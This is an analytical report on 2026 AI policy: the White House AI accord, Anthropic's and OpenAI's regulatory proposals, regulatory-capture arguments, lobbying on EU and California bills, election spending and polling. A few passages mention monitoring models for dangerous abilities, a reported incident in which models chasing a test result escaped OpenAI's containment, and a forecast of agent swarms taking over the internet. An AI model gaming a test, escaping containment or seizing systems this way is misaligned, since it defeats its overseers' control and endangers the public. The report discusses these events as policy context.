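
On 29 September Trump met technology industry leaders and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI. Earlier that day he had said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology and would not support calls for guardrails, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The six signatories were executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and others attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

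The signers of the one-page accord promised four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, an outside auditor or evaluator would check it independently, and a committee of the board would receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length, including a line that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

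Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nothing in it was legally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it established no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. A second AP report said the companies were already doing some of what the accord called for or had previously promised to do it. None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, which had been the point of Amodei's essay 17 days earlier. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. This comparison is generous, because an auditor hired by a company to assess its controls need not have anything like an employee's access.

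The signers disagreed about the pledge's value. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026), Musk described it as "grading each other's homework" and thought this better than companies grading only their own. Amodei called it only "a start". Sacks announced on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

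The accord thus shifted coverage from what government should require to what companies had agreed to do. The voluntary commitments of July 2023 played a similar role, but Biden said at the time that new laws would also be needed. When reporters asked Trump about regulation, he said the country automatically had it through the Justice Department and the FBI.

### The statements of 30 November

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five principles for a law: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Assessments would cover models that a company uses only internally as well as those it sells. After finishing a much more capable model, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next. If a model's abilities passed certain thresholds without matching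 progress in safety, the government could stop its training or use.

Two other provisions bear on the capture debate. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies would remain liable for damage even when they had complied, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay. In October 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic preferred a single national standard to differing state laws. By the following November he was defending the states' right to pass stricter rules, which OpenAI's June blueprint would have removed for these risks.

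Amodei still opposed a pause, which he called "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and planned to test a 14-day waiting period. Reuters observed that 14 days is far shorter than the wait Amodei wanted the law to impose, as Parekh (2026) reported in the newsletter post *AI*. The usual argument for legislation is that a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, but a 14-day test is only a modest demonstration of waiting.

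OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published the same day, called for shared standards among developers but named no law, regulator or penalty. OpenAI wanted evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and proof of adequate safeguards before a developer passes each capability threshold. It suggested measuring progress mainly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It also disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Altman described the plan on X as a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

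Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact. That week Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told Axios that there was "no path forward without regulation". The table compares the year's written requests and promises, none of which describes a legally enforced duty.

| Text | Who would check the models | Could the government stop a model? | Limit on speed | Status |
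|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | CAISI before release; a yearly outside audit | No | None | Proposal to Congress |
| Amodei, June | An agency or authorised private testers | Yes, its release | None | Proposal to Congress |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nobody named | No | Tools for a possible later slowdown | Request to the government |
| Amodei, September | Evaluators inside each company | No | Limits agreed among companies, with government support | Anthropic promised the evaluators; the rest was a proposal |
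| White House accord, September | Company teams and an outside auditor | No | None | Promise by six companies |
| Amodei, November | Agencies or licensed testers; evaluators inside each company | Yes, its training or use | A wait of 60 to 90 days, and safety thresholds | Proposal for a law, with some steps that Anthropic took alone |
| OpenAI, November | Nobody named | No | Limits relative to human intelligence | Proposal for shared standards |

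### Begging, capture and China

News outlets and commentators gave these requests very different meanings. The articles below are examples and do not show how common each interpretation was.

VandeHei and Allen headlined their Axios column on the November statements "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!" and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were begging for limits on competition. "Begging" describes Amodei's essay better than OpenAI's statement, since OpenAI did not ask the government for anything on 30 November. It also makes the companies sound helpless, although each could slow its own work without permission, as both had briefly done. The column does report Sacks's objection that only big laboratories can afford such rules, and safety advocates' reply that small, downloadable models also carry risks.

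Revell (2026), in *Top AI companies call for safety measures*, for Fox Business, presented the September calls as a two-sided debate. The headline continues "while critics warn regulation could stifle innovation", and the summary mentions competition and China as well as model safety. Readers of this headline would probably ask what would be lost by stopping the companies, whereas readers of the Axios column would probably ask why nobody had stopped them.

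Writers on the left and right accused the companies of seeking regulatory capture. The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI*, which favours strong government, argues that the industry welcomes regulation only if it has designed it. It compares the companies to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive who in 2022 asked Congress to put his industry under an underfunded and overworked regulator. The column suggests that the industry could capture CAISI in a similar way, because nearly every AI company belongs to a consortium run by CAISI's parent institute. It also quotes Gary Marcus, who read the White House accord as "We agree not to be regulated".

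The Las Vegas Review-Journal editorial that Times Leader reprinted in September drew a comparison with Nevada, where the power company NV Energy had fought to keep its monopoly. It added that regulation might protect AI companies from liability and calm local opposition to their data centres. It also said that holding back American innovation would not hinder China. Townhall, a conservative site, argued that a costly compliance regime could crush smaller rivals and free models, and would let large companies say they had followed the rules whenever their products did damage.

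The proposed remedies did not divide as neatly as the politics. The editorial offered no new rules. Townhall and the Los Angeles Times columnist, who cited Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, both wanted courts to apply existing law on negligence, fraud and product liability. But Townhall argued that existing law meant Congress need do nothing more, whereas the columnist called it the start of keeping AI under control, and quoted the law professor Zephyr Teachout's demand that police, prosecutors and civil enforcers investigate OpenAI's incidents. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), from the progressive site Common Dreams, reported a much harsher remedy. Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei's November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", and promoted a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful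 for humans to control.

None of the articles about capture has evidence of what the executives intended. They rely on comparisons with other industries, which show that the tactic exists. Some of their claims can be checked against the proposals. OpenAI's blueprint rejected "blanket safe harbors" from liability, and Amodei's November plan would keep companies liable even if they obeyed the new rules, so the charge that they wanted a legal shield looks weak. Whether compliance would burden small firms depends on where a law sets its threshold. Amodei's June proposal covered only models above a certain computing-power threshold, which would spare most of the small custom models that concern Sacks. The suspicion about CAISI is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI wanted to strengthen the agency that would test its products while denying it the power to stop them.

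Townhall also described the Hugging Face incident almost as the reverse of Amodei's account. One of the software executives it quoted said the models "did exactly what they were told to do", which was to get the best possible result on a test, and that OpenAI had failed to contain them. Citing an independent report, Townhall added that OpenAI's engineers had noticed what was happening and let the test continue. Both descriptions may be accurate. But if careless engineers were the cause, this is a poor argument against new rules, since a law on containment and outside inspection would target that kind of carelessness.

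### Are the warnings advertising?

In spring 2026 the public disliked AI executives' warnings, which complicated the old suspicion that the executives were using fear as publicity. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, from March, distinguished between investors and customers. If AI is immensely powerful and dangerous, perhaps only a few companies can build it safely, which appeals to investors but frightens customers. Amodei, whose company Anthropic had raised 30 billion dollars in February, had warned that AI could wipe out huge numbers of white-collar jobs. Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells software to the military, had predicted that AI would weaken the economic and political power of highly educated voters. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, thought the warnings were part fundraising and part self-justification, with "a little part ego, too".

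Sacks complained that the executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Some of the executives had begun to agree, and several told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election, but they could not settle on a more positive message.

According to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*, Amodei repeated his concern about a "serious employment crisis" just after Anthropic unveiled a model so powerful that it gave only a few partners access. In April, Altman called this "fear-based marketing" and said that doomerism had not helped. Axios linked consumers' hostility to local resistance against data centres. In 2025, opponents and officials blocked or delayed 48 data centres worth more than 150 billion dollars. Those communities also worried about electricity bills and water supplies, so executives' speeches can explain only part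 of their anger.

Altman was not a neutral judge, since he sold a rival product and Axios had named him a month earlier among the executives giving bleak warnings. By September he was supporting Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development, and in November he wrote that AI systems far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control. He admitted that supporting limits was "not a natural position" for him. The summer's incidents at OpenAI could explain the change, which leaves little of the distinction he had drawn between Anthropic's warnings and his own company's.

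Paul Keary, who heads a consultancy that advises chief executives, told Axios in the executives' defense that some of them say their warnings reflect genuine concern. Amodei wrote in June that he warned about job losses so that governments and companies would have time to adapt, "not because I am trying to be a 'prophet of doom'". After his remark about extinction, Coxon added, "This is not a marketing stunt". He had just resigned, so he had little reason to promote his old employer. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

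Anthropic also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", in a share-sale prospectus that leaked in September. Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not prove that Anthropic fears its technology, but a legal disclaimer is also an odd place to advertise it.

The companies' actions are more informative. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's September pause slowed them in a race that both were trying to win, and a company that wanted only attention could have issued the warning without slowing down. Investors were not frightened, however. Parekh relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on news of Amodei's second essay. One morning's movement in a volatile share is slight evidence, but it is consistent with the Axios account of who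 likes such messages, whether or not Amodei had thought about the share price.

### What officials answered

Trump's answer hardly changed during the year. He believed that strict rules would slow American companies and help China catch up, and in September he said he was "seeing tremendous self-policing". He spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch over the accord but did not name its members or explain its powers. Amodei also cited competition with China, but he asked the government to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to the country so that American companies could be careful without losing their lead.

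The government still intervened under self-policing. The executive order of June set up a voluntary system under which officials can see top models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, which is why Lawfare's analysis calls the arrangement licensing in practice. Amodei wanted a veto limited to four risks, with protection against arbitrary decisions, but the Commerce Department acted against his company without any law written for the purpose.

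Congress was more sympathetic to the calls. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three main proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. On both points, the proposals are closer to Amodei's November essay than to OpenAI's June blueprint.

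Otherwise the three differ a good deal. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, a requirement similar to one Altman suggested in 2023 and rejected in 2025. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models cause unintended damage to outsiders, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. These provisions resemble several of Amodei's principles, but that does not show that he persuaded the drafters. Legislators may also have been reacting to the hacking incidents, and Trahan was already working on a bipartisan draft with Representative Jay Obernolte in June.

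By early December Congress had passed none of them. VandeHei and Allen wrote that the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay had brought no new laws and "no real enforcement". Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed, while Amodei had estimated in September that a swarm of agents able to take over the internet might be 6 to 12 months away.

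## What AI companies did when specific laws were proposed

A company risks little by asking for regulation when no bill exists. When legislators in Europe and California drafted specific laws, AI companies responded with detailed requests for changes. Those requests and the money spent on the 2026 elections are the best available evidence for judging the accusation of regulatory capture.

### Why an industry might want rules

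The charge rests on a theory that George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, published in 1971. Stigler challenged the common view that governments regulate to protect the public. He argued that industries often seek regulation because the state can do things no company can do for itself, such as paying subsidies, keeping out new competitors and enforcing minimum prices. Voters seldom resist because each of them loses too little to follow the matter, while the companies have a great deal at stake. Stigler wrote that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which operates "primarily for its benefit", though he allowed for exceptions such as special taxes on an industry's product.

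According to an essay on ProMarket that otherwise admires the article, "as a rule" is an overstatement. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's defence of a milder version of the claim. Rules can do good and still favour large firms. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established drug companies can afford it far more easily than small innovators. The American banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs also led many small banks to leave the market.

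A large AI company could favour a safety law without caring about safety, because the law may burden its smaller competitors more. For example, if a law made every AI developer pay for a yearly audit that costs 5 million dollars, a company with 10 billion dollars in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on the audit, while a start-up with 10 million dollars would spend half. If the audit drove out start-ups that would have taken 1 percent of the large company's sales, the large company would have spent 5 million dollars to keep 100 million dollars of revenue.

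Legislators can avoid this by exempting small developers. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, does so with two thresholds (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about new models, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large ones must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

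The start-up in the example would have no duties under SB 53 unless it trained a model of that size, and then only the lighter ones. SB 53 doesn't require audits, but if it required large developers to get the 5 million dollar audit, the smallest of them would pay about 1 percent of its revenue. Revenue is an imperfect measure, since an AI start-up may have billions of dollars from investors and no sales, but the error favors new companies.

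Large companies can still influence the rules that remain. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, warns that the firms supplying legislators with AI expertise are "not disinterested". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central regulator but doubts that AI companies are the main danger. It argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, and that teachers, lawyers, doctors and media companies, whose incomes AI threatens, would also try to sway a regulator.

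### What 17 policy experts said about capture

Stigler's theory suggests looking for companies that want strict rules. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture more broadly, as any policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. By this definition, a company that persuades legislators to pass a weak law, or no law, has captured policy just as much as one that obtains a licence its rivals can't afford.

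Researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, three with EU policy experts and one with a British expert. They did not contact anyone working at the time for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

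Agenda-setting, which here means steering what policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Examples include saying that rules would mean losing an "AI arms race" with China, and publishing voluntary safety policies that become the starting point for law. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academics through funding and computing power came up in 10. Nine interviews covered information management, mostly withholding facts about models and training data. Seven covered the status of executives, whom some politicians enjoy being around, and seven covered influence through the media. Only four experts considered donations important at the time, but the 2026 elections have since made that finding out of date.

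Most of the experts feared that industry would bring about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted it. One said developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, which was a fair point in early 2024 but is no longer true. The other said barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. That argument has held up better, since a 5 million dollar audit would add only half of one percent to that cost.

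Most of the experts also did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample is small, and the counts reflect what informed outsiders believed, so they show which channels worried the experts but not how well those channels worked. Birhane, Angius and colleagues are much less cautious in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms and found that the most common justification for them was that regulation stifles innovation. They call for policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency.

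### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

In May and June 2023, Sam Altman toured world capitals and spoke of the need for global AI regulation. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described what the company had asked for in Brussels, using documents that Time magazine obtained through freedom of information requests. It reported that OpenAI staff met European Commission officials in June 2022 and sent them a seven-page paper that September.

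The draft AI Act placed its strictest duties, including human oversight, on systems it classed as "high risk". OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The company wanted legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed any system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions, and permission to make urgent safety updates without waiting for a new official assessment.

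OpenAI got most of this in the version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023. That version dropped the amendment and no longer treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It instead gave developers of foundation models a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing the use of copyrighted training data. OpenAI told Time that it had supported this separate category for foundation models. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said, "They got what they asked for." But Microsoft and Google had argued for similar changes, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI influenced the result.

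The contrast in Time's headline between public and private positions needs a qualification, because the paper dates from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT and eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licences. A company may change its mind in that time, particularly about models much stronger than GPT-3. The better evidence of a double standard is from May 2023, the month of the Senate testimony, when Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act. He soon withdrew the threat.

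Stigler's model fits this episode badly, because OpenAI was asking for lighter duties on itself. Microsoft and Google wanted the strictest duties to fall on businesses that use a general model for a risky purpose, and those businesses are often smaller than the companies that build the models. That would shift costs onto small firms without creating a barrier to entry. Small developers lobbied as well. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the act with a broad exemption for open-source models, and two mentioned the French start-up Mistral, whose co-founder, a former senior official, had pressed for a provision that would spare it.

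### SB 1047 in California, 2024

The next proposal came from Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California. His bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost at least 100 million dollars to train. According to a California State Assembly committee summary, developers of these models would have had to set up safety programmes before training, assess the risks afterwards and submit to outside audits. The bill also protected whistleblowers and created a state Division of Frontier Models.

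No large technology company publicly backed California's AI regulation bill, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Google opposed it unless legislators amended it, Meta had "concerns", and IBM opposed it outright, consistent with its 2023 Senate testimony against a new agency. Meta wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator called the bill a ploy by market leaders to shut out small rivals, although the market leaders were fighting it.

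OpenAI (2024) objected to California's bill in a letter to Wiener of 21 August, arguing that only the federal government should regulate the most advanced models, because their dangers concern national security and differing state laws would slow American companies down. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. In the letter, OpenAI objects to state officials enforcing rules on biological and nuclear risks, but not to the rules themselves.

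In the letter, OpenAI also named the federal bills it supported. It described one as giving Congress's backing to the government's AI Safety Institute, another as widening researchers' access to computing resources, and a third as paying for AI education. OpenAI wanted federal rules in place of state ones, but none of these bills would have required it to do anything. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had put a federal licence first on his list.

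In a July letter, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written, but would if legislators made a long list of changes. It thought that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so a state agency that prescribed them would often be wrong. It wanted companies to write and publish their own safety plans, and the state to punish lies about them. A company whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share liability for it. Anthropic's changes would also have let the state act before any harm occurred, against companies that published no plan, failed to carry it out or misrepresented it, and against imminent catastrophic risks. The New York Times story that the NZ Herald carried left this out and reported that Anthropic wanted government involved only after real harm.

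Some of the requested changes would have suited Anthropic commercially. It wanted to delete a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, saying the section had nothing to do with catastrophes. Other changes did not fit the capture theory. Anthropic wanted a state agency to have the power to raise the bill's threshold, which would exempt more companies, and wanted to spare businesses that cheaply adapt someone else's model.

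Legislators accepted many of the changes and refused many others. On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he added that Anthropic was not certain of this. In this second letter Anthropic called the burden on companies like itself feasible and said the bill largely exempted smaller ones. According to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have come under the bill, supported it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, criticised it. The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15.

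Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, mainly because of its threshold. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He thus rejected the bill over the feature that best answered the charge of regulatory capture. Exempting small firms reduces safety, so the demand that a law leave start-ups unaffected conflicts with the demand that it catch every dangerous model.

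### SB 53 and Anthropic's earlier requests

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, exactly a year after the veto. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls it the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, but said it would have preferred a federal law. The table compares five of Anthropic's requests from July 2024 with the two California bills.

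| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August 2024 amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| No new Division of Frontier Models | Division removed, but some of its powers moved to another agency | No new regulator; the state's emergency office receives reports |
| Companies decide what their safety plans contain | State guidance on plans, and compulsory audits | Companies write and must follow their own plans, which have to cover ten topics |
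| 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Unchanged | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| No identity checks on large buyers of computing power | Checks kept | No checks |
| Shared liability if a poor plan contributes to a catastrophe | Plans count when courts assess liability | No new liability; fines for breaking the law's own rules |

Anthropic got nearly everything it wanted that would make the law lighter, but not the liability clause, which its letter had called the core of its proposal. Legislators also removed compulsory audits, which would have burdened developers. According to a California State Assembly analysis from July 2025, the audits were to begin in 2030. The law caps fines at 1 million dollars per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual sales for a company above the revenue threshold.

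The table fits the suspicion of regulatory capture, with a company writing its own law, and it fits equally well with a company giving sensible advice that legislators took after a veto had shown them what the governor would not sign. The final text is stricter than the July version in one place. It counts an incident as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, while the July version set the number at 100.

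OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. Legislators granted a small part of this request by letting the state's emergency office accept a federal standard for reporting incidents in place of California's if the federal one is at least as strict or substantially equivalent.

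### Federal preemption, 2025 to 2026

The two companies differ most plainly on federal preemption of state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that the federal government shield developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with a federal body. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Amodei argued in The New York Times that the ban was too blunt because it would have blocked the states without creating a federal rule. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, but Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December.

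Wanting one national law is not by itself a sign of capture. A national law can be stricter than any state's, and 50 sets of rules burden small companies more than large ones. The important thing is what a company offers in place of the state laws, and OpenAI's offer has improved. In 2024 it endorsed federal bills that gave it no duties, in 2025 it offered voluntary cooperation, and in its June 2026 blueprint it accepted compulsory tests, though without a government veto. Anthropic also changed its position, first preferring one national standard and later defending stricter state laws. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI wanted regulation only at the federal level, while Anthropic supported regulation by states such as California and New York.

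### Rival money in the 2026 midterms

By then both sides were paying for election advertising, mostly through super PACs, which are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Leading the Future exists to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and the politicians who support them. It wanted a single national approach, and its money came mainly from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Public First Action, a non-profit tied to three super PACs, backed candidates who favour stricter oversight. Anthropic gave it 20 million dollars in February, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that it had raised 80 million,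 half of it from Anthropic.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic gave the money as a company. Both companies stressed that they were independent of the groups, though OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future. Public First Action also received millions from donors whose names are not public, which conflicts with its campaign for transparency. Meta planned to spend $65 million on elections in the states, where most AI law was being made, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

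Voters could easily miss what the money was for. Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 campaign, whose advertisements discussed whatever voters cared about and didn't mention the industry. An advertisement for a Utah congresswoman quoted Trump's praise of her, and one for an Oregon congresswoman praised her for standing up to drug companies. Such advertisements do almost nothing to persuade the public about AI, but they may work well for gaining access to legislators, and they leave little trace in news coverage of AI.

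The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about 8 million dollars against him and Public First 15 million for him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the totals after the November election:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
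|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Spending in the midterms | At least 54 million dollars | More than 63 million dollars |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |

The win rates are a poor measure of influence. Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that both networks had largely withdrawn from most general-election contests. Winners are also not bound to their backers' positions. Leading the Future spent over 2 million dollars on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and Donalds then endorsed state regulation of AI. Wiener won a seat in the House with Public First's help. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) judged that candidates were not clearly winning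 or losing on AI alone, and the Democratic wave in November does not make the effect of the issue easier to isolate.

Brockman had helped pay for a campaign against Bores, one of the few legislators in the country who had written an AI safety law. After heavy protest from OpenAI employees over the race, he backed out of a second donation of 25 million dollars to Leading the Future. Five months later, he and Altman published their call for shared limits on AI.

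### Telling a sincere request from a strategic one

The simple version of the capture charge, that AI companies want rules in order to shut out small competitors, fits poorly with what some of them asked for. A company with that aim should resist exemptions for small competitors, but Anthropic asked California to widen its exemptions, and Altman told the Senate in 2023 that small companies should be spared. OpenAI, Google and Meta mostly asked legislators to regulate them less, which is the kind of influence that worried the experts in Wei and colleagues' study.

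Exemptions do not rule out a subtler strategic motive. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they spend nothing extra while their competitors have to catch up. Anthropic had published its own safety policy in 2023, and in an August 2024 letter it complained that some companies still had none. SB 53 therefore cost Anthropic little and its less careful large rivals somewhat more. But a company that believed its safety policy was necessary would also want everyone else to have one, so either motive would lead Anthropic to support SB 53.

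Support for a rule is better evidence of sincerity if the rule would burden the company more than its rivals, or would give power to officials it cannot expect to please, as Amodei's veto proposal of June 2026 would have done. A sincere company should also ask for roughly the same thing in private letters as in public, and should keep asking when the government changes. Anthropic did better than OpenAI on the second point in 2025. But its July 2024 letter asked legislators to drop the agency that would have enforced SB 1047, and two years later Amodei wanted an agency that could block a model. He attributes the change to better evidence of danger. A critic could say that Anthropic became keener on strict rules once it was ahead.

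Lobbying records are not enough to tell which of these accounts is right. Disclosures list the bills and the sums but leave out most of what people said at the meetings. Companies also lobby through trade associations, so a company may back a bill under its own name while its association fights it. A congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said these associations generally oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI. Sincere supporters of regulation will also object to a badly drafted law. Every objection in Anthropic's letters could come from someone who feared catastrophe and thought the bill would not prevent one, or from someone protecting a business. People within a company also disagree, as OpenAI's employees did when they objected to their president's donations.

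A legislator can judge a proposed law without settling any of this, by asking who it binds, who enforces it and what happens to a company that breaks it. Endorsing the SAFE AI Act would be much better evidence of a company's sincerity than endorsing SB 53 was. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and impose liability on developers, and no company can meet those two provisions by publishing a policy it already has.

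## What surveys show about the public and about officials

Legislators weighing a company's request for regulation must also consider voters. American pollsters have surveyed the public about AI many times since 2023, but they word their questions so differently that a gap between two firms' results often comes from the wording rather than a change in opinion. Only a question repeated by the same pollster can show a trend, and few of those go back to 2023.

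### Worry about AI

Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans each year since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share choosing more harm fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026.

Young adults have become more negative about AI since 2023, whereas the country as a whole has done so only since 2025. Among people aged 18 to 29, 30 percent thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 27 percent in 2024, 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. Because the overall figure was one point lower in 2026 than in 2023, older Americans must on average have become slightly less negative over that period.

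Quinnipiac University, which polls by telephone with live interviewers, asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In its report *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share expecting more harm rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, when the pollster interviewed 1,397 adults. The share expecting more good fell by only 4 points, to 34 percent, while the share with no opinion fell by 7, to 11 percent. Much of the rise may have come from people who had no opinion in 2025 and expected more harm a year later, though the totals cannot show whose views changed. The share who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose even more, from 56 percent to 70 percent in March 2026.

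In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, 63 percent were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. Gallup's measure moved the other way for part of that time, but the two questions differ, and a person can believe that AI does as much good as harm and still be very worried about it.

### Support for regulation

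The earliest figures come from a YouGov poll of 1,001 people in July 2023, two months after Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI, commissioned the poll. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* reported that 56 percent supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14 percent did not. Respondents also preferred slowing AI development to speeding it up, by 72 percent to 8 percent.

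Pollsters without such a stake began repeating their questions later. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 percent in April 2025 to 74 percent in March 2026. With samples of this size, chance alone could easily produce a rise almost that large.

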